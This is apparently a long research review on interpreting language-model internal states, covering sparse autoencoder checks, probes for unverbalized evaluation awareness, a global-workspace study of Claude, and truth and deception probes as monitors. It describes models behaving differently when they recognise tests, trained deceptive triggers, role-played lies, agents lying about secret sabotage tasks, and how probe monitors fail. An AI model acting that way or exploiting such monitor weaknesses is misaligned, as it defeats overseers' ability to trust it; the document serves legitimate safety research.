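Grindrod chose the example because it is unusually tidy, and the features do describe the word's role in the sentence. But they don't break its meaning down into simpler parts, because the most active feature already stands for "grow". The idea that features are the simpler parts of word meanings is even less plausible with larger dictionaries, whose tens of millions of features far outnumber the words they are supposed to explain.

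Grindrod also argues that features can rebuild an internal state without being parts of its meaning. If we printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut every sheet into ten strips, we could reuse some strips to rebuild several words, but the strips wouldn't be units of meaning. He concludes that features belong in the same network of relations as words. This requires features to be countable, which isn't guaranteed, because features are directions and there is always another direction between any two. He replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning".

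His argument is about how models capture the meanings of words, but a holist could make the same argument about internal states. If the cat state is closely connected to states for litter trays and retractable claws, and hardly at all to states for barking, then "cats" fits better than "cats or cat-like dogs".

Holism, however, has its own trouble explaining error. Suppose a model connects the cat state with barking because of a few odd passages in its training text. If every connection helps determine what the state means, this one slightly changes that meaning rather than making the model wrong about cats. To call the connection a mistake, the holist has to say which connections determine meaning and which don't. Comparing neighbours also makes sameness of meaning a matter of degree, so the answer might be only that the state is closer to "cats" than to "cat-like animals".

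### Tests that separate content from cue

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suggest three ways to narrow the candidates. They studied whether models can detect changes to their own internal states. In an earlier experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the vector for a concept to a model's internal state and asked whether it noticed an injected "thought". Claude models sometimes did. But the test compared altered runs only with normal ones, so a model could have succeeded just by detecting that something was unusual.

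Singh and colleagues added a case that separates the two explanations. They left the internal states alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Gemma-3-27B never reported an injection on normal runs, but it reported one on 10.9% of runs with an injection and 48.5% of runs with only the strange prompt. Its reports therefore seem to depend more on whether something is strange than on whether there was an injection.

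The researchers recommend the same approach for internal states. A feature that seems to represent an intervention might only be detecting that the state vector is unusually long. To find out, a researcher needs to test the feature on long vectors with no intervention, and on interventions that don't produce a long vector. For the cat state, the equivalent cue might be descriptions of typical cat behaviour.

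| Passage | Cats | Cats or cat-like dogs | Typical cat behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Shiba washes its face and ignores its owner | no | yes | yes |
| A cat fetches sticks and walks on a lead | yes | yes | no |
| A toddler curls up on a windowsill and licks her hand | no | no | yes |

If the state is active only for the cat that fetches sticks, the result fits the interpretation that it represents cats. If it is also active for the Shiba, the contrast case doesn't settle what the state represents, because it could still represent cats and misrepresent this dog. This is the disjunction problem again, and a researcher needs to see what happens next in the text.

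Suppose a passage describes the animal's behaviour at length and only then says that it is a Shiba. After that, the state should be much less active if it represents cats, but should stay active if it represents cats or cat-like dogs, because the animal is still a cat-like dog. If the activity drops, the model is at least treating the earlier activity as something to correct.

Singh and colleagues also recommend checking that a feature generalises as its proposed content would suggest. A state about cats should respond to tabbies, hairless cats and words for cats in other languages. Whether it should respond to lions depends on whether the proposed content is domestic cats or the whole cat family. The researcher has to decide this before running the test, because otherwise she can adjust the label to fit whatever she finds.

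The third recommendation is to look at how later processes use the feature. For example, some flea treatments for dogs contain permethrin, which is poisonous to cats. A researcher could ask a model about using one on an unspecified pet and add the cat state to its internal states. If the model then warns that the treatment could kill the animal, it is using the state as information about cats. A state that meant "cat or cat-like dog" wouldn't justify such a firm warning, since the treatment is suitable for a cat-like dog such as a Shiba. But the model might give the warning only because the edit made the word "cat" more likely, so the researcher should check that adding a state for the word alone doesn't have the same effect.

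Singh and colleagues describe these kinds of evidence as stronger but "still defeasible". A critic could always propose that the state means "cat, or cat-like dog that the text hasn't yet identified as a dog". This fits the Shiba passage both before and after the text reveals that the animal is a dog. It fits the flea treatment case less well, because the warning would be wrong even for a dog that hasn't been identified as one.

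### What no test would settle

Some candidates would remain after every test. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", since the two always occur together. The cat state could likewise be about cats or about undetached cat parts. No passage could separate these candidates by including one without the other.

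If the surviving candidates predict the same behaviour for every possible input and every possible edit, a researcher who wants to predict or change the model's behaviour loses nothing by choosing the simplest label. The same problem arises for people, since Quine's example was about a human speaker. If we are still content to say that people have thoughts about cats, this kind of indeterminacy is no reason to deny that a model has states about cats.

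The choice between candidates matters much more when they agree only on the inputs that someone has tried. "Cats" and "cats or cat-like dogs" give the same predictions for a thousand passages that don't mention a Shiba, but different predictions for one that does. A researcher who has tested only the first thousand needs a better test to choose between the two hypotheses, and hasn't yet found a deep indeterminacy in the model.

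There is also disagreement about whether behaviour is all that matters. If content depends on history, no test on the finished network could settle what its states represent, as Søgaard's two identical models illustrated. In Donald Davidson's similar "Swampman" case, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical copy of a person, with no past. On traditional selection theories, the copy's brain states aren't about anything. Landau and Keren explain that Nicholas Shea accepts this for the copy's first moments but thinks the states acquire content as the copy learns from its successes and failures.

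On Shea's view, content could become more definite over time. If a model had read almost nothing about Shibas, there might be no fact about whether the content of one of its states includes them. If developers then trained the model on thousands of veterinary questions where confusing the two animals led to wrong answers, training could give the state a function that excludes dogs. The state's response to a Shiba passage, previously neither a success nor a failure, would then count as an error.

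## How does the choice of demonstration change what a result shows?

As the Shiba example showed, the passages a researcher chooses influence which label seems right for a state. A demonstration is the case a researcher picks to show a result, including the domain, the labels she gives her probe, the examples she displays, and what she compares them with. Every study has to make these choices, and a poor one can make a finding look much stronger than it is.

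### A domain with known answers

In the Othello and Karel experiments, researchers could check their probes against known answers, but nobody has a list of the features a language model uses to process a novel. Researchers therefore often test a method on artificial data, where they know the right answer because they built it into the data.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with four kinds of sparse autoencoder. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, built each artificial internal state from about 20 of them, and checked which directions the autoencoders recovered. When all the directions were equally common, one kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When the researchers made a few directions common and most of them rare, as features tend to be in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three kinds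 only 7% to 9%.

So a near-perfect result in the tidiest domain was a poor guide to results in even a slightly less tidy one. The usual measure of quality did not reveal the problem. In the second test, all four autoencoders accounted for a respectable-looking 71% or so of the variance in the internal states. With a real language model, a researcher would have seen that figure but had no way to find out about the missing features.

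The same comparison can also give different results in different domains. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extracted far more structure from networks trained on chess games than from networks with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller difference for language. They suggest this is because most words are rare and each tends to go with a particular meaning, so the input already has the kind of structure that a sparse autoencoder is designed to extract. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare. Success on chess is therefore no evidence that the same method finds what a network has learned about language.

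### What else differs between the two groups?

To train a probe for good reasoning, a researcher needs examples of good and bad reasoning. The probe will learn whatever separates the two groups, which may have little to do with reasoning.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, looked for features of good reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B. They took attempts at problems that an automatic scorer had rated from −1 to 3, and labelled 1,000 high-scoring attempts "good" and 1,000 low-scoring ones "bad". They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the model's internal states for these texts. To measure how well the features separated the two groups, they used a silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are tight and far apart. The score was 0.79 for a small subset of the features,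 but 0.005 when all of them were included.

The 0.79 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had picked those features for their ability to tell the groups apart. The results of several checks they ran also count against the reasoning label. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, without using the model's internal states, separated the groups quite well, with an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good example scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance.

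The good and bad attempts differed in obvious ways. The good ones had a median length of 1,211 words, against 453 for the bad ones, and 99% of them put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones. A classifier that used only length, the box, and whether the model had finished its reasoning reached an AUC of 0.70. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their features mostly separate finished solutions from unfinished ones.

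That may be slightly too strong. The 0.70 figure has a margin of 0.20 either way, and the word-counting classifier did better than the three cues, perhaps because good reasoning also uses different words. But the checks show that someone could recover much of the difference between the groups without looking inside the model. A fairer contrast would pair finished, correct solutions with finished, wrong ones of about the same length.

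### Ten probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers care about it because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. They usually look for it in what the model writes, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

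A probe might detect evaluation awareness that a model doesn't mention, but to test the probe, a researcher has to know which prompts the model took for tests. To reveal this, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it believed it was under evaluation, and to leave evaluation out of its written reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers by default. Telling the model in the prompt that this was an evaluation raised the figure to 94.3%, and telling it that this wasn't an evaluation lowered it to zero.

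The researchers built ten probes from the original model, which attached no special meaning to the sign, and used them to predict when the trained model would produce the sign. Four probes came from contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Six came from written reasoning in which the original model remarked on being tested. The table shows the probes' median AUCs across four sets of prompts, measured just before the model began to reason. Each of the last three rows covers two probes fitted to the same labels by different methods.

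| Source of the probe | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Sixteen pairs of prompts | 0.485 |
| Four of those pairs | 0.553 |
| One pair from Anthropic | 0.555 |
| One pair the researchers wrote | 0.445 |
| Remarks that the user might be testing the model | 0.519 and 0.542 |
| Remarks that the question looks like a test question | 0.642 and 0.477 |
| Remarks of either kind | 0.661 and 0.635 |

The probes worked best at this position, but none did well. Donnelly and colleagues also tried 12 neutral directions, and the 95th percentile of those directions' scores was 0.692, higher than the score of any of the ten probes.

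The probes also gave different results on the same prompts. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the best probe scored 0.794, while the one built from sixteen pairs scored 0.477. The sixteen-pair probe would have looked very good if shown only on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, where it scored 0.931. But it may only have detected the format of the BBH prompts. Every one began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

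One reason for the disagreement is that "evaluation awareness" covers more than one thing. The sign tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that the question looked like a test question (correlation 0.42), but its correlation with remarks that the user might be testing the model was slightly negative (−0.09). A probe that accurately detects suspicion about the user could therefore still do badly here, because the researchers compared it with a sign that tracks something else. The extra training may also have moved the information to directions that probes built on the original model don't cover.

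A direction that predicts the sign poorly can still control it. Adding the sixteen-pair direction to the model's internal states at six layers raised the sign's frequency on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%. Pushing the states the other way reduced it on WildChat from 14.8% to 0.9%. A researcher would have reported success with this direction after only editing the model, but failure after only trying to predict the sign.

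### The strongest twenty activations

Suppose a researcher collects every token on which the cat feature from the earlier example is active, and there are 10,000 of them. She reads the 20 where it is most active. All 20 are in passages about cats, so she labels the feature "cats". A colleague then checks all 10,000 and finds that only 1,500 fit the label. (The numbers are invented.)

| Activations, strongest first | Tokens | Fit the label "cats" | Share |
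|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 21 to 1,000 | 980 | 880 | 90% |
| 1,001 to 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 12.5% |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,500 | 15% |

The researcher made no mistake about any of the passages she read, but they were the top 0.2% of the activations and very unusual. If she had picked 20 at random, about three would have been expected to fit the label. The chance that all 20 would fit is 0.15²⁰, or about 3 in 100 million billion. In a random sample of 100, probably between 8 and 22 would have fitted, few enough to show that something was wrong with the label.

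How to interpret the feature depends on whether its weaker activations affect the model's output. If only the top 1,000 activations have an effect, then 900 of the 1,000 that matter fit the label, and "cats" is a fairly good description. If the weaker ones also have an effect, the feature may represent something broader, such as grooming or small animals, that cats activate most strongly. The researcher can test this by deleting only the weak activations and measuring how the model's predictions change.

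Bolukbasi and colleagues described an error of this kind in BERT and called it an "interpretability illusion". Researchers still commonly label features from the tokens on which they are most active, which can lead to this error. Nagilla and colleagues, for example, labelled two features this way. One responded to "matrix", "theta" and digits, which suggests mathematics. The other, feature 4205, responded to "think", "formula" and "remember", and they describe it as a feature for procedural and evaluative language. But it also responded to common function words, so they call this label suggestive rather than definitive.

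Using a language model to write the labels doesn't remove the problem if the model is also given only the strongest activations. Giving it a sample from the whole range of activations, along with passages where the feature is inactive, helps more.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Even a label that fits most activations may show little about what training did. To test this, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on randomized versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions, they replaced every weight with random numbers of the same average and spread. In others, they kept only the trained token vectors or used the network as it was before its first training step.

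A language model wrote a description of each feature. The researchers then marked tokens in various passages, and a language model used the description to judge whether the feature was active on them. In many settings, particularly with larger networks, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

The researchers also ran a control in which each token got a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to roughly chance. A random network can't have learned about cats, but in the ordinary random versions it receives the same vector whenever "cat" occurs and scrambles it in the same way each time, apart from the effects of the surrounding text. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction that responds to "cat", and the description "the word 'cat'" gets a high score because it is accurate.

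Trained and random networks did differ in how many tokens each feature responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token i. A feature that is active only on "cat" has an entropy of 0. One whose activity is spread equally over "cat", "kitten", "whiskers" and "purr" has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, which fits the idea that later features are more abstract. In the random networks it generally stayed lower. High entropy isn't enough to show abstraction, though, because the control with constantly changing vectors had high entropy too.

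One defense of sparse autoencoders, which Heap and colleagues raise, is that the autoencoders may be describing the random network correctly, since preserving the identity of words is a simple kind of computation. Heap and colleagues also stress that their result concerns average scores, and that autoencoders may still find features in trained networks that random ones lack. The scores also sometimes differ between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in networks with a single layer, and Heap and colleagues found relatively low scores for their smallest random networks.

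These replies defend the method, but they don't justify inferring from a high average score that a network has learned concepts. To claim that a network has learned a concept, a researcher needs to show what the trained network's features do that a random network's don't.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In different versions, they fixed its output directions at random values, let them move only a little, or fixed the weights that decide when each feature is active. On internal states from real language models, the best versions came close to fully trained autoencoders. Their labels scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether editing features changes only the intended fact, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

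The last pair of figures is the most worrying, because researchers often treat a successful edit as the best evidence that they have found something real in a model. But the restricted autoencoders were still partly trained. Even the version with fixed output directions could learn when to use each one. In the version whose directions could move a little, each direction had to keep a similarity of only 0.8 to its starting point, which left up to 36% of its squared length free to change (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). So these results show that an autoencoder can score nearly as well without learning its directions freely, but not that learning is irrelevant.

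### A global workspace in Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic use a method called the Jacobian lens to label a model's internal states with words. The lens assigns a direction to each token in the vocabulary. The J-space component of an internal state is the part that the researchers can rebuild from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

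They compare the J-space to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They claim that Claude models can report what is in the J-space, bring a concept into it when told to, reason with its contents, and use them for many different tasks. More routine processing, such as continuing a text fluently, mostly doesn't require the J-space.

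The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they asked the model to think of a sport, swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" changed its answer accordingly. They also swapped the "France" direction for "China" on several prompts, and the model then gave China's capital, language and continent.

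These examples were presumably chosen because they are easy to follow, so it matters how typical they are. Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, like the one about the spider, and chose the replacement for that step at random from the same category. The swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

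The France example is less typical. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right answer 76 times, or 40%. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101, or 53%. The swap worked poorly for number words and most reliably for countries, the category the France example comes from.

The researchers found that swaps tended to fail when the lens had barely detected the original concept. For the number words, they suggest that the model may do simple arithmetic outside the workspace, or that it may represent small numbers in the workspace along directions the lens misses. The second explanation is reasonable for a method they describe as imperfect, but it could explain away almost any failure, so it needs a test that finds the missing directions by another method.

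The researchers also tested whether any direction that encodes "spider" would have worked as well. They found the unspoken concept without the lens, by averaging internal states over prompts that implied it in different ways. They then split the result into its J-space component, which typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the rest. The 28% fell to 6% when they also held the relevant J-space directions at their original values to prevent the concept from re-entering J-space.

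Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against another worry, that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer, "8". If it did, swapping "spider" and swapping "8" should work at the same depth.

The J-space also mattered for some tasks and not for others. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it kept writing fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. This contrast held across eight passages, and it would be hard to explain if the swap had simply disrupted the model or made it favour French words.

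These controls make the work much stronger than a collection of striking readouts. They support the claim about reasoning better than the claim about reports. The lens finds directions by their effect on the model's words, so Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expected those directions to have some connection to what the model reports. But the method doesn't guarantee that changing "spider" to "ant" will change the number of legs the model gives.

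The word "workspace" suggests more than the experiments set out to show. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and they say that the model lacks some features of the brain's supposed workspace, such as clearly separate processors that compete to enter it and signals that loop back to them. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic says that it invited comments from independent experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that the report was still changing in May and June 2026, partly in response to their questions. Such questioning is a useful safeguard because outsiders will probably ask for different tests than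 the original researchers would.

### The same lens on another model

The workspace study also includes cases where the lens seems to reveal that a model has recognised a test, with readings that include words such as "fake" and "fictional". Donnelly and colleagues tried the lens on their modified Qwen model, where they could check its readings against the § sign.

They scored 22 ways of turning its readings into a prediction. One used the words "fictional" and "simulation", following the Anthropic study, and had a median AUC of 0.531. The best used a longer list of words about tests minus a list about ordinary use, and reached 0.717. It scored 0.821 on WildChat but only 0.516, close to chance, on prompts containing hints of a test environment. Because the researchers picked it as the best of 22, the 0.717 is probably slightly too high.

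This doesn't refute the Anthropic examples, because Qwen is a different model and Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the workspace sometimes encodes recognition of a test. A few well-chosen examples are consistent with a high rate of missed cases, and readers can't estimate that rate from them.

### What a chosen example can do

Examples that a researcher has picked can still be good evidence, depending on the claim. The spider example counts against the claim that language models never work out an unspoken middle step when answering a question, and one sound case is enough to refute that claim, even if many other swaps fail. It doesn't refute the more cautious claim that models seldom do this, because a single example can't show how often it happens.

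A good example also makes a vague idea precise enough to test. The France example turns the claim that a workspace "broadcasts" its contents into a prediction that the same edit will change the answers to questions about a capital, a language and a continent. Anyone can then try the same kind of edit on months or number words and count the failures, as the researchers did.

To judge a chosen example, a reader needs to know how many others the researcher tried. Suppose an edit has no effect on a model's reasoning but produces the predicted answer by luck 2% of the time. A researcher who tries it on 100 questions has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and that success will look as convincing as a real one. In the spider example, the 50 further questions with random replacements make luck a very poor explanation.

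## What does an existence proof justify, and what does monitoring require?

The spider example needed only one sound case because it was evidence against a claim about what language models never do. A probe that provides excellent evidence against such a claim can still be useless to a developer who wants to monitor a model for lying, because monitoring requires readings that are right in nearly every conversation, including kinds of conversation that nobody has tested.

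### Two claims with different logic

An existence claim is that there is at least one model m, and some set of conditions c, under which m represents a property X:

∃m ∃c R(m, c, X)

One well-controlled case establishes that some model represents X, which refutes the claim that models trained on text never do, a claim of the form ∀m ∀c ¬R(m, c, X). Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that a network trained only on lists of moves never represents the board. It would remain one even if no other network trained on Othello represented the board.

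A monitoring claim is about rates. Call a case bad if it has the property the alarm is for, such as a lie, and good if it doesn't. The claim is that the hit rate, r, is high enough and the false-alarm rate, f, is low enough across the cases that come up in use:

r = P(alarm | bad)

f = P(alarm | good)

Overall rates can still mislead, because a probe that detects 95% of lies might catch nearly all lies of the common kinds and none of a rare kind. So the claim that a probe is fit for monitoring also needs tests on kinds of input that its training data left out.

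*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) contains figures that support an existence claim well and a monitoring claim badly. It re-examines the truth probes of Marks and Tegmark. Some of these were trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, and tested on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. A classifier that saw only the wording got 49% of the new statements right, no better than a coin toss. The probes got 97% right in models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Something in those models' states distinguishes true statements from false ones, and it isn't the wording. (This is still only decodable information, since the comparison doesn't show that the models use it.)

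But when the training statements used "larger than" and the test statements used "smaller than", the probes classified only 7% of the test statements correctly in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. The wording classifier got every statement wrong, probably because any pair of numbers that makes "larger than" true makes "smaller than" false. A monitor that relied on the smaller model's probe would have labelled most true statements false and most false statements true after this one-word change.

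### Why finding nothing proves less

Suppose a probe g gives different readings for two internal states. The states must differ, because a single state would have produced a single reading. Equal readings don't show that the states are the same:

g(h₁) ≠ g(h₂) implies h₁ ≠ h₂

g(h₁) = g(h₂) does not imply h₁ = h₂

A probe that reads only the first number in a list gives (0.2, 0.9) and (0.2, −0.9) the same score, however much the second number affects the model's output. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states the general rule that a comparison can establish that two things differ, but not that they are the same. So when a probe gives two states the same score, that doesn't prove the model lacks a distinction between them.

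When a probe separates two groups of new texts, the model's states differ between the groups, though perhaps not in the way the researcher's label suggests. When a probe fails, the researcher may have used the wrong kind of probe, the wrong layer or the wrong labels, as with the linear probes for black and white discs. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lying did worse than chance on five other types of truth, with an AUC of about 0.28, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. The first probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the model has no general representation of truth.

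A negative result still counts for something if the researcher knows how often the probe would have found the property. Suppose that r is 95% and f is 1%, and that a model is as likely as not to have the property. If the probe finds nothing, the probability that the model has it falls to

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.99) ≈ 4.8%

This is reassuring only if the 95% figure is correct. Anyone arguing that a model has no deceptive states therefore has to establish a monitoring claim first.

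### One right alarm in 106

How far to trust an alarm also depends on how common bad cases are. If b is the share of cases that are bad, then the share of alarms that are right is

rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b))

The table applies this to one probe, which catches 95% of bad cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones.

| | Balanced test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Good cases | 1,000 | 999,900 |
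| Bad cases caught | 950 | 95 |
| False alarms | 10 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 99% | 0.9% |

The probe looks excellent on the balanced test. In use, only about 1 in 106 alarms from the same probe is correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

A second monitor can filter out many of the false alarms. Suppose a slower monitor with the same two rates examines the 10,094 flagged cases and makes its mistakes independently of the probe. It will pass on about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms, so nearly half of the cases that reach a person will be real. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because both monitors may well misclassify the same conversations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposes using probes as a first layer of defence. Probes need very little extra compute because they mostly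 reuse numbers that the model has to compute anyway.

Many papers report only an AUC, which doesn't show how a probe performs at the low false-alarm rates a monitor needs. *Social Priors* (2026) reports both AUC and hit rates at low false-alarm rates for a truth probe, which it used as a research tool, not as an alarm. Across 15 models, the probe's median AUC was 0.96, but its median hit rate was only 50% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 76% at 5%. On the million cases in the table, the 1% setting would catch 50 of the 100 bad ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. The test had only 200 statements, so even the 1% figure is rough.

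Developers also have to decide what counts as one case. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) includes this decision in an audit that a probe should pass before its scores are used as alarms. Suppose an AI agent takes 50 steps to finish a job, and a probe checks each step with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the probe's errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm on 39% of honest jobs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The same paper cites a critic with an AUC of 0.94 and reports that acting on its verdicts could make a system less successful.

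### Truth probes and the word "not"

Early truth probes did badly on negated sentences and could do worse than guessing. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b. When trained only on positive statements, the probes classified 37% to 41% of negated scientific statements correctly.

They also tested Burns and colleagues' method, which needs no labels. It takes a statement and its negation, has a probe give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and trains the probe to minimise

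(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. A probe can make both terms zero without any information about truth, by assigning probability 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one. At two of the three layers Levinstein and Herrmann tried, the probes did almost exactly that. Their accuracy was 50% to 57%.

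Later work has explained much of the trouble with negation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain facts in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0 on negated facts. They ranked nearly every false statement above every true one, so they separated the two almost perfectly but with the sign reversed. In the middle layers, probes trained on plain facts also worked well on negated ones. *Truth is Universal* reports a classifier that correctly classified 94% of simple statements and 95% of more complex lies.

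The 2023 results were good evidence that the probes tested were not lie detectors, but weak evidence that models don't represent truth. Levinstein and Herrmann left open, as a largely empirical question, whether language models have beliefs.

### What else separates lies from honest answers?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) extended probing from true and false statements to deception by the model itself. They trained linear probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on held-out scenarios of strategic deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the probes' AUCs as 0.96 to 0.999.

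The same paper explains how a probe with scores like these could be tracking something other than truth. If the prompt calls for the right answer in every training example, "true" and "the answer the prompt calls for" label every example identically, so a probe trained to detect one is also trained to detect the other. If later prompts call for false answers, the two sets of labels are opposites, so the probe's AUCs for the two properties add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.08 for truth on those prompts scores 0.92 for the answer the prompt calls for.

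The model still contained information about truth under one version of the deceptive prompt, even though a probe refitted for that condition scored 0.080. A probe that the researchers had left unchanged scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both probes had been perfect on new examples where the model complied, but the refitted one had learned the wrong thing.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 responses from three models and checked whether the probes would flag the characters' false statements. Many probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt, so that the prompt no longer gave the label away.

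To find out what the probes were tracking, the researchers built three further tests in which a likely substitute for truth pointed the wrong way:

- **Likelihood:** the prompt included a scoring rule that rewards false answers, along with examples of such answers, which made a false answer the more probable one.
- **A character's belief:** the model played someone who privately held a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, with no instruction to express it.
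- **Compliance:** the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)", which is right but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

A new linear probe, trained partly on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three tests, whereas every earlier probe failed at least one. This is encouraging, but the same researchers designed both the probe and the tests, so other researchers should design the next test.

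Deception probes that score almost perfectly on benchmarks may fail under new conditions, a drop that *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) calls the "probe fragility gap". The paper considers whether the probes detect a correlate of deception, or whether deception occupies several dimensions and a single direction captures only part of it. Its experiments, which varied the style of the training examples, suggest that much of the fragility comes from how researchers train the probes.

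### Where would the labelled lies come from?

To measure r and f for a deception probe, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks such examples. They worry most about strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. They describe three ways an example can look strategic when it isn't, or may not be.

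A model's deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without planning to. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and it probably does this without any goal about what Alice believes. To tell a reflex from a plan, a researcher has to change what the target of the deception believes and see whether the behaviour changes too. For example, a dog that only wants to play may whine at the door as if it needs to go out. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining works.

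It may also be role-play. In one widely used test, the model is told that it is a secret service agent whose facility has had a security incident, and the President then asks about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance, but added stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. It seems to have been writing a scene, and an author isn't lying when a character lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on a scenario with a similar problem, in which the model plays a trading bot that can trade on an illegal tip and then has to answer its boss's questions about the trade.

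The prompt may instead have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. But after the role-play prompts, telling it to stop playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini. So in the first case, the model may not be lying when it calls itself Qwen, even though this contradicts what it says elsewhere.

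Researchers could label examples using a model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes an explicit plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues think this works for current models but is incomplete. Every example labelled deceptive would mention deceiving, so a probe could score well by detecting those mentions, and researchers couldn't measure how often it misses deception that the model doesn't write about.

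### The newest probes, in tests and in use

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems by leaving intent out. They look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model believes to be false, and train mostly on cases where the transcript alone is enough to tell whether a statement is one. For instance, a model might misreport the result of a tool it has just used. Many of the 163,016 transcripts in their dataset end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by an honest or a dishonest reply.

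The same method lets a falsehood probe detect sabotage. The researchers gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something else as well. After each step they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", to which "No" was a lie if the agent had been working on the secret task. They then compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No".

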